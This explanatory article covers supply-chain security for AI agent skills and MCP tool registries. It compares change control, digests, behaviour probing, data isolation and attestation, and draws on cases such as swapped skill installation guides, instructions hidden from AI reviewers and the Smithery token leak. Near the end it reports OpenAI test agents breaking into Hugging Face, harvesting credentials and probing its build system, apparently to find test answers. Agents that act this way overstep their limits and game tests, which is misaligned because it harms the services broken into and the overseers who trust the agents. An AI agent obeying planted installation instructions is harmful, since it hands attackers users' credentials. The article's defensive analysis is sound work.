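Change control is much older than agent registries. NIST, the US standards agency, includes it in Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls. Under control CM-3, an organization decides which kinds of change need approval, reviews each proposal with its security effects in mind, documents the decision, carries out the approved changes and keeps the records for a set time.

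| Control | What it asks for | In an agent registry |
|---|---|---|
| CM-4 | Analysis of a change's effects before anyone makes it | The reviewer compares the new version with the old one |
| CM-5 | Limits on who can make changes, with an option to require two people | No single account can publish a release |
| AC-5 | Separation of duties | The author can't also be the approver |
| AU-3 | Records of what happened, when, where, with what result and who was involved | A change record for every release |
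| AU-9 | Protection of those records from tampering | Copies that the registry's administrators can't edit |

NIST wrote these controls for organizations that manage their own systems. A public registry takes changes from thousands of strangers, and it isn't obvious who should approve those changes. A second maintainer at Ledgerline would know whether Ledgerline meant to release 1.4.3. Registry staff would be harder for the thief to impersonate, but they know less about the tool. A customer such as the accounts department knows what its own agent should be allowed to do, but few customers have time to read code.

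The author and approver of a change have to be two people, not just two accounts. If a thief who controls an administrator's account can appoint a new approver, they can both write a change and approve it. Appointing an approver should therefore also need a second person's consent.

### What a change record contains

A change record states what someone changed, from which digest to which, who made the change, who approved it and when. For an honest release of invoice-reader 1.4.3, it might look like this:

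| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact and versions | `ledgerline/invoice-reader`, 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 |
| Package digest | 7c1e… to 93b4… |
| Source commit | 52ab… to 8d0f… |
| Tool definition digest | 3fa2…, no change |
| Reason | Newer image library, to close a security hole |
| Author | Ines Moreau, Ledgerline |
| Checks | Read all changed code; rebuilt the package separately and got 93b4… |
| Earlier rejected attempts | None |
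| Approver | Tom Adeyemi, registry review team |
| Times (UTC) | Submitted Friday 09:10, approved 14:35, released 14:40 |
| Type of change | Normal |
| Version to restore if this one fails | 1.4.2, 7c1e… |
| Hash of the previous record | c58e… |

The digests are the most important part of the record, because a thief's file could carry the same version number. The unchanged definition digest shows the accounts department that the model reads the same text as before. Naming the checks also lets an investigator tell later whether a careful reviewer missed the problem in a bad release or nobody reviewed it.

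### Hash-chained audit logs

An administrator can edit an ordinary database of change records without leaving a trace. A hash-chained log makes this harder. Each record comes with a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1 ‖ record *n*)

In a toy version, each record is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of 3 × previous hash + 7 × record. Starting from 0, the records 20, 35 and 62 produce the hashes 40, 65 and 29. If somebody changes the second record from 35 to 36, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 72 instead of the recorded hash, 65.

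But an administrator who can write to the whole log can also replace the hashes. The second hash becomes 72, and the third becomes 50, because 3 × 72 + 7 × 62 = 650. The log is then consistent even though it is false. SHA-256 would not prevent this, because calculating it requires no secret.

The remedy is to keep the latest hash where the administrator can't change it. An auditor who wrote down 29 before the edit can recalculate the chain through the third record, get 50, and know that someone has rewritten the history. The administrator can still rewrite records added since the auditor last copied the hash undetected, so copying it once a day leaves up to a day's records exposed. A registry could easily post its latest hash to a public log every few minutes.

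### Docker's catalog and JFrog's registry

Docker runs a catalog of MCP servers that comes close to this model. According to Docker (2025), every server it builds for the catalog is pinned to one Git commit, and automated checks reject entries without a pin. Each night a program looks for newer commits in the publishers' repositories. For each server with newer commits, it opens a separate pull request, which is a proposed change that people can inspect and discuss before merging. An update to the invoice reader would appear as a request to move from commit 52ab to 8d0f, with the changed code available for inspection.

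AI agents (Claude Code and OpenAI Codex) do the first review, reporting what the new code does and assigning a risk level. A sample report on Stripe's agent toolkit covers 23 commits and rates the overall risk as medium. Because the code might contain instructions aimed at the agents, Docker runs them in isolated containers, where they have no direct internet access, can't edit the code they are reading and never receive the company's secret keys. This limits the damage a manipulated agent can do, but the agent can still wrongly pass a change, so Docker leaves the final judgment to people.

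Docker's human review of updates may not last. In December 2025 its staff still read the review reports by hand, and only critical findings blocked a merge, while high and medium ones produced warnings. But the company planned to tune the rules so that it could approve and merge most updates automatically. The separate approver for those updates would then be a program, and an attacker can write instructions to it in the code under review. A safer compromise would be to automate approval only for updates that don't change tool definitions, network addresses or dependencies.

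It is also uncertain whether the reviewers can catch a real attack, since by then they had found programming errors with security consequences but nothing malicious. Docker's example of the danger is postmark-mcp, an impostor package in which one added line secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker. A reviewer reading 23 commits has to notice a change that small.

Docker's records are fairly durable. Git history is a hash chain, because each commit includes the hash of the one before, and everyone who has copied the repository holds an outside copy of those hashes. The reviewers' comments and approvals are less secure, because GitHub stores them in its own database and not in the Git history.

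JFrog, which sells package management software to companies, takes a more automatic approach. Its announcement, *From Agentic Risk to Agentic Confidence*, says the JFrog registry checks each MCP server against the customer's policies before anyone can use it, and lets the customer control access to individual tools. The announcement doesn't specify whether an approved server is checked again when it changes. Buyers should ask, because a check that runs only at admission would miss changes made to an invoice reader after it was approved.

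### A proposal for verified skills

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that a signature alone should not make an agent trust a skill. Until someone has verified the skill's behavior, a person must approve every irreversible action the agent takes with it, such as sending an email. But people who receive too many approval requests will stop reading them. Verifying the skill before the agent starts lets the skill carry out the actions on a declared list without asking each time.

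A later change to a verified skill is especially dangerous because the new text would inherit the old permissions. In Metere's design, any change to the content therefore cancels the verification. An agent must get a person's approval to edit a skill it has loaded. The log records the decision and the hashes before and after the edit, even if the person refuses. An approved edit creates a new skill that someone must verify before the next session.

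The design lacks separation of duties. A skill's manifest names one signer and has no field for a second approver, so an author with signing authority could approve their own work. The audit log is hash-chained, but Metere assumes that no attacker has compromised the log's storage, so the threat model would not cover an administrator who rewrote the whole chain.

Metere also proposes checking the log against the changes made to the agent's files. Every change should match an approved action in the log, and every approved action should match a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check caught all the planted mismatches and raised no false alarms. The faults were of the four kinds that the check catches by definition, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The check compares actions and targets but not content, as Metere acknowledges. If the accounts agent is allowed to write to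 a payment file and puts the wrong bank account in it, the check still passes.

### A proposal for certified skills

A November 2026 proposal uses an exam to decide admission. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, ask whether a skill makes an agent better at its job. An earlier benchmark they cite found no significant effect for 92 of 98 skills, so the question is reasonable. Their exam works as follows:

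1. The registry logs the skill's digest.
2. The examiner picks a secret number and logs a commitment to it and to the exam's rules.
3. A public random number that didn't exist at the time of the commitment is combined with the secret to generate the test tasks. The author can't fit the skill to them, and the examiner can't choose convenient ones.
4. The agent tries every task with the skill and without it.
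5. A running score starts at 1 and rises when the skill helps. The registry admits the skill if the score reaches 20.
6. The examiner reveals the secret, and the registry publishes the transcripts so that anyone can recompute the decision.

In a simple version of the scoring, a task that the agent passes only with the skill multiplies the score by 1.25, and one that it passes only without the skill multiplies it by 0.75. Fourteen wins in a row would be enough to reach a score of 20, since 1.25¹⁴ ≈ 22.7. A useless skill's score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the examiner looks at the score after every task. In simulations, repeating an ordinary t-test after each task admitted useless skills between 20% and 34.5% of the time, although the test's nominal error rate was 5%.

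The exam does not test safety, so Thursday's invoice reader, which still reads invoices correctly, could earn a certificate while sending every invoice to the attacker. A security reviewer can still use the proposal's treatment of resubmissions. In the simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times got through 42.4% of the time when each attempt had its own error limit, but only 2.4% when all its attempts shared one.

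An attacker can resubmit a malicious change after it is rejected. If a reviewer catches it nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Attempts with nearly identical code are not fully independent, but a registry that doesn't record rejections still gives attackers a large advantage. The change record should include rejected submissions, and the registry should look more closely at publishers who make repeated attempts.

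### Updates that nobody stopped

Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a timeline for the cloned skills that reached 1.7 million downloads. In early July 2026 an attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and its skills under a similar publisher name. The skills first appeared on July 5 as unchanged copies of the legitimate ones on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel. On July 11 the attacker edited the skills' installation guide to include a command that downloaded and ran a program for stealing credentials.

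The listings kept their names and install counts. The skills trended throughout July, and Zenity noticed them only on August 1. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, three weeks after the malicious change. The number of victims is unknown, because the 1.7 million figure includes repeated installs and combines the counts for several skills.

A reviewer who approved the skills on July 5 would have been right to do so. The missing safeguard was a comparison of the July 11 files with the earlier ones before users received them. Zenity doesn't report whether any scanner checked the skills again after the change, but nothing stopped the new version from reaching users. A publisher's signature would not have helped, because the publisher was the attacker.

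The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July. Researchers spotted one in less than two hours and the other in less than one. PyPI doesn't require a second person to approve uploads, so this is some evidence that fast checks after publication can provide much of the protection of review before release without delaying honest publishers. Two hours is still long enough for an agent that updates automatically to install a bad release. The packages may have been caught sooner than the skills partly because an upload to PyPI creates a new release for scanners to examine, while the skills changed under existing listings.

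### Reviews that passed malicious skills

In the TrojanPony campaign, security checks passed a malicious skill. Since July 2026 an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills, which worked like the originals but included added program files that installed a password-stealing trojan on Windows. The security company AIR exposed the campaign on November 26. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the copies was still on skills.sh three days later, with passes from the security services Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk.

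Most of these skills were look-alikes from a publisher users had never trusted, so they were not silent swaps. But the campaign also included real swaps. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the attacker used a stolen access token to alter 20 repositories belonging to a real developer. Requiring a second person's approval could have blocked those changes, unless the token also allowed its holder to turn that requirement off.

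Passes from three scanners add little if all three miss the same problems. A pass also needs to identify what the scanner examined. An audit page on skills.sh, such as Gen Agent Trust Hub's *analyzing-supply-chain-malware-artifacts* (2026), gives the auditor, the date and the verdict. That page records a pass in March, which is useful in December only to someone who can confirm that the files are still the same. They need a digest to do that.

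Reviewers have improved their tools since the first attacks on skills. In February, VirusTotal (2026) described using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read an entire skill, including its scripts, and summarize its actual behavior rather than its stated purpose. In October the company published an analysis of 35,878 skills, followed by a separate article, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), whose title indicates that attackers now write for the reviewer as well as for the agent. Human approval doesn't guarantee safety either. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* recounts how maintainers of a popular skill marketplace merged AIR's deceptive test skill after a few days.

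Stricter scanners can block legitimate skills. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on his firm's collection, and it flagged 15 of the 53 as skills not to install. Almost all of those were official plugins from established vendors. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) confirmed malicious payloads in 76 cases among 3,984 skills. If a scanner wrongly rejected legitimate skills at Churchill's rate of 28%, a collection of that size would produce about 1,100 false alarms. One firm's plugins can't establish the general rate, but a registry that blocked everything its scanner flagged would probably lose many good skills, and staff would soon learn to override the scanner.

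Reviewing updates should be easier than reviewing new skills. A person who has already approved the old version needs to read only what changed, and a new instruction in an installation guide to download and run a program is easy to spot. If a registry doesn't have enough reviewers to check everything, it should prioritize changes to artifacts that many agents already use.

### Emergency fixes, rollback and withdrawal

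Suppose criminals begin exploiting a security hole in invoice-reader 1.4.2 on a Friday, and review normally takes three days. Following the usual process would leave customers exposed over the weekend, but if the registry waives approval for urgent fixes, attackers will call their own releases urgent to avoid review.

A reasonable emergency procedure shortens the review but still requires a second person's approval. The approver reads the changed lines and the tool definition, marks the record as an emergency and sets a deadline for the full review. If the deadline passes without a full review, the registry should warn everyone who has installed the version. Customers who delay installing new releases would also need an exception for emergency fixes.

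Rolling back returns users to an earlier version, which the registry must have kept. This can conflict with the protection against old releases in TUF and in Metere's design, which rejects an older manifest after receiving a newer one. Ledgerline can avoid the problem by re-releasing the 1.4.2 code as 1.4.4, with its own change record. The approver can skip most of the code review, but should check whether the old code brings back a known security hole.

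Withdrawing a version delivers no new code, so it can safely require less approval than a release. One person could suspend 1.4.3 on suspicion, while restoring it could require two. The registry should still record the suspension, since a mistaken or malicious suspension could stop the company from paying its suppliers. It should keep the withdrawn file but deliver it only to investigators.

Removing a skill from the registry doesn't remove it from users' machines. TechRadar reported that in the Paperclip case, people who had installed the skills had to delete them by hand. The agent's software should therefore check for withdrawals regularly, not only during installation. A running agent may need to stop at once. Metere proposes unloading a skill at its next controlled action if the skill's signer has lost authority, but lists the details as an open problem.

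Registries have also been slow to remove skills that researchers had already exposed. Some skills from a campaign documented in February were still available when *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) came out in May. Copies make removal harder. The original TrojanPony account had disappeared by late November, but 413 forks (copies of its repositories under other accounts) were still online. A withdrawal notice listing the malicious files' digests would let software recognize exact copies under any name, but an attacker could evade detection by changing a single byte.

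## The view that agents must check behaviour as well as bytes

A reviewer can read every file in a skill and still miss instructions that an agent will later follow, because they may be on a web page that the skill links to. That page, like the code behind a remote tool, can change without affecting the skill's digest or signature. Supporters of behavior checks therefore want users to test what a tool does, or limit what it can do, as well as verify its bytes.

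### AIR's swapped web page

In June 2026 the security company AIR tried this with a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to build a web page using Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR got the skill into a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and the ones that skills.sh uses, all rated it safe.

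The skill instructed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine documentation. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker could have used it to read any file the agent could reach.

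AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. There is better evidence for the method, because Hoppe later examined the pull request, the review and the skill file on GitHub. In September the file was still available there, and Hoppe found no malicious code in it. Its setup steps tell the agent to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", to install the software if it is missing, and not to bother the user with the details. Only the address was wrong, and Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same guide for a new product.

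A link in a skill can also turn bad without the author intending it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes domains that skill authors had apparently included as examples and that now redirect to scam sites. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw them, so a scanner that followed the link might have found nothing wrong. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a related weakness in llms.txt files, which websites provide for AI models to read. In these files on 120 domains, researchers found unclaimed references that criminals could exploit.

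### How ProbeID compares a tool's answers

ProbeID, the system by Chen and colleagues, identifies a tool by its responses instead of its description. It works in five steps:

1. When the owner approves a tool, ProbeID generates test inputs, called probes, from the tool's input schema. They include extreme values and different combinations of optional fields.
2. It sends the probes to the approved tool and saves the responses, leaving out fields such as timestamps that differ on every call.
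3. Before the agent uses the tool again, ProbeID secretly picks some of the saved probes at random and resends them.
4. It scores each new response against the saved one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and averages the scores.
5. It refuses the tool if the average is above a threshold. If several tools share a description, it picks the closest match, or none if two are nearly tied.

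The threshold has to allow for the luck of the draw. For a tool that always gives the same answer to the same question, the basic version sets it at

threshold = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2*m*),

where *m* is the number of probes. That comes to 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. If any difference in a response counts as 1, a check with 512 probes refuses the tool only when more than 6% of its responses have changed. An invoice reader that substituted the attacker's bank account on one invoice in twenty would probably get through. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in their own tests, where replacements that changed one answer in twenty passed on 14 of 22 locally run tools. They then devised a sharper rule. Using every saved probe, it refused all the replacements whose answers differed from the originals by more than the tool's normal variation.

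### Eleven weeks of replays

Chen and colleagues also ran 16 published MCP servers on an isolated computer, each pinned to an exact version. They recorded the responses of 59 tools and resent the same probes eleven times over 77 days. These are the seven tools that changed:

| Tools | Difference from the first recording | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Conditions at 1.00; forecast between 0.48 and 0.71; air quality between 0.23 and 0.29 | New weather data |
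| AWS documentation recommender | 0.10 after a day, rising to 1.00 by day 55 | The documentation service it queries |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80 after a reinstall, then steady | A validation library that words its error messages differently |

The server programs ran on the researchers' own computer, so the changes in the first four tools came from outside services that the programs call. A digest of every downloaded file would not have revealed these changes.

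None of the seven changes is evidence of an attack, and ProbeID cannot distinguish an attack from an update. In a separate test, one version of it rejected every legitimate update that altered a tool's answers. ProbeID can also react to changes on the user's side. During the study, someone renamed a folder on the test computer, which changed the answer from a tool that lists the folders it may open. Chen and colleagues left that tool out of the count.

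Having too few probes is also a problem. When Chen and colleagues applied a fixed rule with at most 32 probes to the final replay, it caught only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had one saved probe each. With one probe, the formula gives a threshold above 1, so no response could fail.

### ProbeID in a working agent

Chen and colleagues tested whether the checks help in practice by giving an agent 16 benchmark tasks and replacing the servers behind its tools with ones that returned some wrong values. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. ProbeID raised no false alarms when the servers were genuine. The benchmark scored every task as a success either way, so a company that only monitored whether its agent finished its work would not have noticed the replacement.

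The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes didn't detect the change. One does calculations on tables of numbers the user has already stored. The generator wrote probes for tables that didn't exist, and the original and the replacement returned the same error.

The invoice reader would have this problem too. Its input schema defines `file` only as text, so a generator working from the schema would produce made-up file names and record the resulting error messages. The owner would need to supply realistic test invoices.

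Even good test invoices would not expose Thursday's swap, because the tool still reads invoices correctly. Pinning the tool's definition is the better defense against that swap. ProbeID is more useful if the invoice reader runs remotely and starts returning the wrong bank account while its definition stays the same.

An attacker who learns the probes can answer them correctly and cheat on everything else. Testing can also have side effects, so a tool that makes payments should be probed only in a sandbox, which the operator of a remote tool may not offer. Checks can also take many calls. ProbeID made about 500 per check when it used all its saved probes. Looking for exact matches on 32 probes took about a fifteenth as many calls and left 8 tasks with wrong values instead of 9, so the smaller check seems good enough for tools with predictable answers.

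### Limiting what a signed tool can leak

A tool can leak data without changing its answers, and comparing answers cannot reveal such a leak. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the data available to the tool.

Their main example is a signed tool much like the invoice reader. It sends documents to an outside text-recognition service, which the company allows to receive invoices but not salaries. The agent first uses the tool on a salary sheet, and hidden code in the tool keeps a copy. When the agent later submits an invoice, the hidden code attaches the salary sheet to the request. The signature is valid and the destination is on the company's approved list.

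Aun and colleagues tested this attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defense from Meta that restricts which files and addresses a tool can reach. In every trial, it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed the salary sheet. The miss reflects a limit of the approach more than a bug. Among 91 further variants of the attack, a list of approved addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server and none of the 20 that used an approved address.

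Their alternative, germline execution, runs each call in disposable copies of the tool. A trusted program called the broker controls everything the copies receive and send. If a call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet, it goes as follows:

1. When the company installs the tool, the broker starts a clean process that has the tool's code but never receives any user data.
2. For the call, the broker makes a copy of that process and gives it only the invoice. It delivers this copy's request to the text-recognition service, records the response and discards the copy.
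3. It makes a second copy for the agent, which may see both documents, and gives it both.
4. If the second copy also sends a request to the service, the broker doesn't deliver it. It compares the request with the first copy's. If the two are identical, it replays the recorded response; if not, it logs the difference and returns a blank.
5. The second copy returns its result to the agent, and the broker discards it.

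The hidden code runs in both copies, but the copy that can reach the service never had the salary sheet. Most calls in the study needed only one copy, because everyone receiving the data was allowed to see all of it. A tool that must remember something between calls, such as a login session, keeps it in a store that the broker manages. Only copies with the right clearance can read that store.

Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorized disclosure in 153 attack runs with their system. With the defenses they compared it to, and with a weakened version of it, 5.9% to 74.5% of runs leaked data. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool each time.

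They also prove that what a destination receives can't depend on the contents of documents it isn't allowed to see. The proof is more important than the count of attack runs because it covers any code the publisher might sign, including attacks nobody has thought of. It depends on five assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker, and it ends before the next one starts. Leaks through the timing of requests are outside the proof.
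- The clean process contains no user data.
- The operating system's core, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels on its data are all correct.
- File names and the ordinary arguments of a call are public, and anything secret travels as a labelled document.
- A service's response may contain anything that service is allowed to see, so the broker labels it that way.

A sixth assumption, that all copies get the same clock and random numbers, matters only when a logged difference is used as evidence against the publisher.

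The fourth assumption looks the hardest to meet in practice. Agents often paste text straight into a tool's arguments, and if the accounts agent did that with a salary sheet, the broker would treat the salaries as public. Somebody also has to label the company's documents and keep the labels up to date.

The system deals only with disclosure, so a tool could still return the wrong bank account, and the text-recognition service could misuse the invoices it is allowed to see. Only part of the benefit applies to remote tools. The broker can control what data reaches them, but it can't collect evidence against them because it can't make copies of a program on someone else's server.

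### The reply from defenders of integrity checks

Defenders of digests and signatures reply that a behavior test only samples what a tool does, while a digest covers every byte. Imagine an invoice reader that changes the bank account for one supplier, whose invoices make up one in every 10,000 possible inputs. The chance that 512 random probes include even one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵¹² ≈ 0.05,

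or about 5%. If the same change were in a file that the company downloads, the digest would differ every time. An attacker can do better still by waiting for a particular date, which no test before that date would trigger.

They can also argue that some of the failures came from incomplete pinning. The three tools changed after a reinstall because the researchers had pinned each server's version but not the libraries it depends on. A full lock file would probably have prevented this. AIR's attack would have failed if the marketplace had required authors to put installation instructions inside the skill's folder, where a digest covers them.

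This is a good argument for covering as much as possible with digests, and that should be the first step. For example, an invoice reader doesn't have to run on someone else's server. But weather data can't come in a fixed file. A digest also doesn't help with the signed tool that leaks salaries, because the hidden code was already in the release that the owner approved. For tools that handle confidential documents, restricting the data looks like a better second step than probing, since it doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker will do.

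### Whether a remote service can prove what code it runs

For services that must stay remote, the nearest thing to a digest is remote attestation. A provenance attestation describes how someone built a file, whereas a remote attestation describes the software that a particular machine has started. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps a program isolated even from the machine's own operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives a clear account of the procedure. Applied to a remote invoice reader, it would look like this:

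1. The accounts agent's software sends the server a random number.
2. The server's processor produces a report containing that number and a measurement, which is a hash of the program and settings it started with. It signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The software checks the signature, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the one the owner approved.

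The random number stops the server from replaying an old report. A report can also cover an individual answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a scheme in which the report includes a hash of the input and the response, so the user can tell that the measured program produced that response.

If this worked for the invoice reader, Ledgerline could no longer change the measured code unnoticed. But the user still needs to know which measurement to expect. In the IETF's general attestation model, which *TrustMee* (2026) follows, a separate party supplies the expected values. The owner can avoid relying on that party by saving the measurement at approval, but then, as with any other pin, every legitimate update needs a new approval.

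The measurement also covers only what the program loads at startup. In the *Proof-of-Guardrail* design, the processor measures a safety filter at startup and the developer's agent loads afterwards, so the report covers the filter but not the agent. A remote tool that loaded its working code after startup would have the same gap. Users also have to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer.

Several groups have adapted attestation to agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Omega, which runs agents on AMD and NVIDIA hardware and checks attestations to help control their tool calls. Tests of Omega found that tool servers without such attestation were trivial to impersonate. A related design, AttestMCP, makes its checks when the client and server first connect. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) proposes attested "leases" meant to establish trust in a remote tool when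 it runs.

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), Metere uses "attestation" to mean a signed document that a server publishes about itself at a fixed address, rather than a measurement of running code. The agent's software verifies the document before using the server. Adoption had barely begun when the proposal came out in May 2026. Public MCP servers did not publish these documents, so the software had to rely on a statement signed locally on the user's side. Chen and colleagues object that checks made at admission don't reveal later changes in behavior.

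Judging by the logs, the AWS recommender's drift appears to have come from the documentation service behind it. If so, full attestation would still have missed the drift, because the server's own program was the same on day 55 as on the first day. To rule out tampering, a user would also need attestations from the documentation service and any other service it consults.

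## How far the registry operator must be trusted

The views differ in how much they rely on a registry's operator. Publisher signatures and pins rely on the operator only to deliver files, whereas review before release relies on it to withhold unapproved files. The official MCP Registry and several recent failures give some idea of how far operators can be trusted.

### What the official MCP Registry checks

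The MCP Registry, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft, requires fairly little trust because it stores records but no code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its records. In July 2026 it was still a preview, and its documentation warned that data resets might occur before general release, so users can't count on it for a permanent history until then.

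Most users never contact the MCP Registry directly. Its maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch new records about once an hour and pass them on to users' software. Users therefore also depend on the marketplace's operator, which could change a record in its own copy.

The registry ties each name to an account or a domain. The README on pkg.go.dev lists four ways to prove ownership. To publish `io.github.ledgerline/invoice-reader`, Ledgerline can log in to GitHub or publish from a workflow in one of its own repositories. To use a name based on its domain, it has to prove ownership through the domain's DNS records or website.

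The registry also looks for evidence that the package's owner agrees to the listing. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* gives a different rule for each type:

| Package type | What the registry looks for | What the record fixes |
|---|---|---|
| npm | The server's name in the package's `package.json` file | Package name and version |
| PyPI and NuGet | The server's name in the package's README, where a comment may hide it | Package name and version |
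| Container image | A label in the image with the server's name | A tag or a digest |
| MCPB bundle (a downloadable file containing a server) | The letters "mcp" in the download address | The address and a SHA-256 digest |

These checks stop a stranger from listing Ledgerline's npm package as their own, because the stranger can't edit the package. They do much less against a stolen account. A thief with Ledgerline's GitHub login can create a new npm package, write `io.github.ledgerline/invoice-reader` in it, and publish a record that points to it. This satisfies the rule that a package's owner must agree to the listing, because the thief owns the new package.

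Container images have a more basic problem. Suppose the record for invoice-reader 1.4.2 points to an image with the tag `1.4.2`. Nobody can edit the record after publication, but anyone who controls Ledgerline's account at the image registry may be able to move the tag from 7c1e to e40b. The MCP Registry checks the label only when someone publishes a record, so it would not detect the move, and users would get different content from the same record. The MCP Registry already accepts digests for images and could close this gap by requiring them.

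Bundles are better protected than images, even though the MCP Registry doesn't check their hashes. A publisher who submits the wrong hash only causes installations to fail. If someone later replaces the file on GitHub, any client that compares the file's hash with the one in the record will detect the change. Model Context Protocol's documentation states that clients do make this comparison, but many developers write those clients. Four major coding agents failed to make a similar check on plugins, so it would be wise to test each client. But the ownership rule for bundles is weak, because "mcp" in an address doesn't show who controls it.

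### An ownership check that passed when it couldn't run

To read an image's label, the MCP Registry has to contact the registry that stores the image. That registry may refuse if it has received too many requests. Before version 1.7.9, the MCP Registry's software accepted the record after such a refusal without reading the label.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that any logged-in publisher could attach their own server name to an image they didn't control. The software already rejected the other package types when it couldn't get a proper answer.

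The flaw could have helped an attacker prepare a swap, though it didn't let anyone alter an image, and the database rates its severity at 3.5 out of 10. An attacker could have listed Ledgerline's genuine image as `io.github.ledgerline-tools/invoice-reader`, waited for customers to approve it, and then published a new version that pointed to a malicious image. The attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills did much the same by copying files. The flaw would have made the initial listing more convincing, because a customer who inspected the record would have found Ledgerline's real image.

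A digest pin would have correctly accepted that first image, then blocked its replacement until the owner approved the change. A rule that accepted only Ledgerline's signature would have rejected the replacement outright. TUF would not have helped, because the registry had accepted the record and would have signed it as usual. A public log would have let Ledgerline search for records that mentioned its images, but few publishers would think to look for their own files in records published under other people's names.

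The general remedy is for a check to fail when it can't run, as Go's does when its log is unavailable. Upgrading to version 1.7.9 stops new false claims. The maintainers would also need to recheck the registry's old container records to find any it had already accepted.

### One token for more than 3,000 apps

GitGuardian, a security company, found a much more dangerous flaw in June 2025 at Smithery, a registry that also builds and runs MCP servers for their publishers. The attack needed only an ordinary submission:

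1. Publishers gave Smithery a GitHub repository with a settings file that named the folder to build from. Smithery didn't restrict this setting, so GitGuardian's researchers entered `..`, which means the folder above. On Smithery's build machine, that was the home directory of the account that ran the builds.
2. The build software copied the directory into the researchers' container. Their build instructions sent them a list of its files and then the contents of one file, which held a token for Fly.io, the cloud service that ran Smithery's servers.
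3. Smithery needed the token for Fly.io's image registry, but it also gave control over running machines. It covered 3,243 apps, most of them hosted MCP servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own service.
4. The researchers used the token to run commands on a hosted server with full administrator rights. They recorded its incoming traffic and found a client's key for an outside service in one of the requests.

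GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13. Smithery replaced the token on June 14 and completed its fix on June 15. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

An attacker could have made any of these servers return false answers or steal its users' keys, and most of the usual protections would have missed it. Ledgerline's signature on its source code would still have been valid. Users had no copy of the running program to compare with a pin, and a public log of releases would have had no new entry. A pin on tool definitions would have caught an instruction added to a description but not a program that copied keys. ProbeID might have noticed false answers but not stolen keys. Even remote attestation might have failed, because GitGuardian ran its commands on machines that had already started.

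Limits on credentials would have helped more. If Smithery's token had worked only for storing images, the researchers couldn't have used it to enter running servers. Customers could have reduced their losses by giving each server a short-lived credential with few permissions, but GitGuardian found that most MCP servers used long-lived keys. A company that ran a pinned copy of the same server on its own machines would not have been exposed to this attack. Customers therefore have to trust an operator that runs tools far more than one that only lists them.

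### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changed any artifacts

Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, also stores datasets and small web applications called Spaces. Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the test. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the test's answers, which they had guessed the company might store.

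The agents got in by uploading a dataset whose settings made Hugging Face's software read private files and then run the agents' code. They then collected credentials, including 136 keys from one stored object. Whether they could have replaced an artifact depends on what those credentials allowed, and the answer differs between Hugging Face's own software and the models it hosts for others.

The agents could have tried to change Hugging Face's own software. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they gained write access to some of the company's source code repositories and opened a pull request to test its build system. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) adds that rules on what the build system could run blocked the attempt to compromise it.

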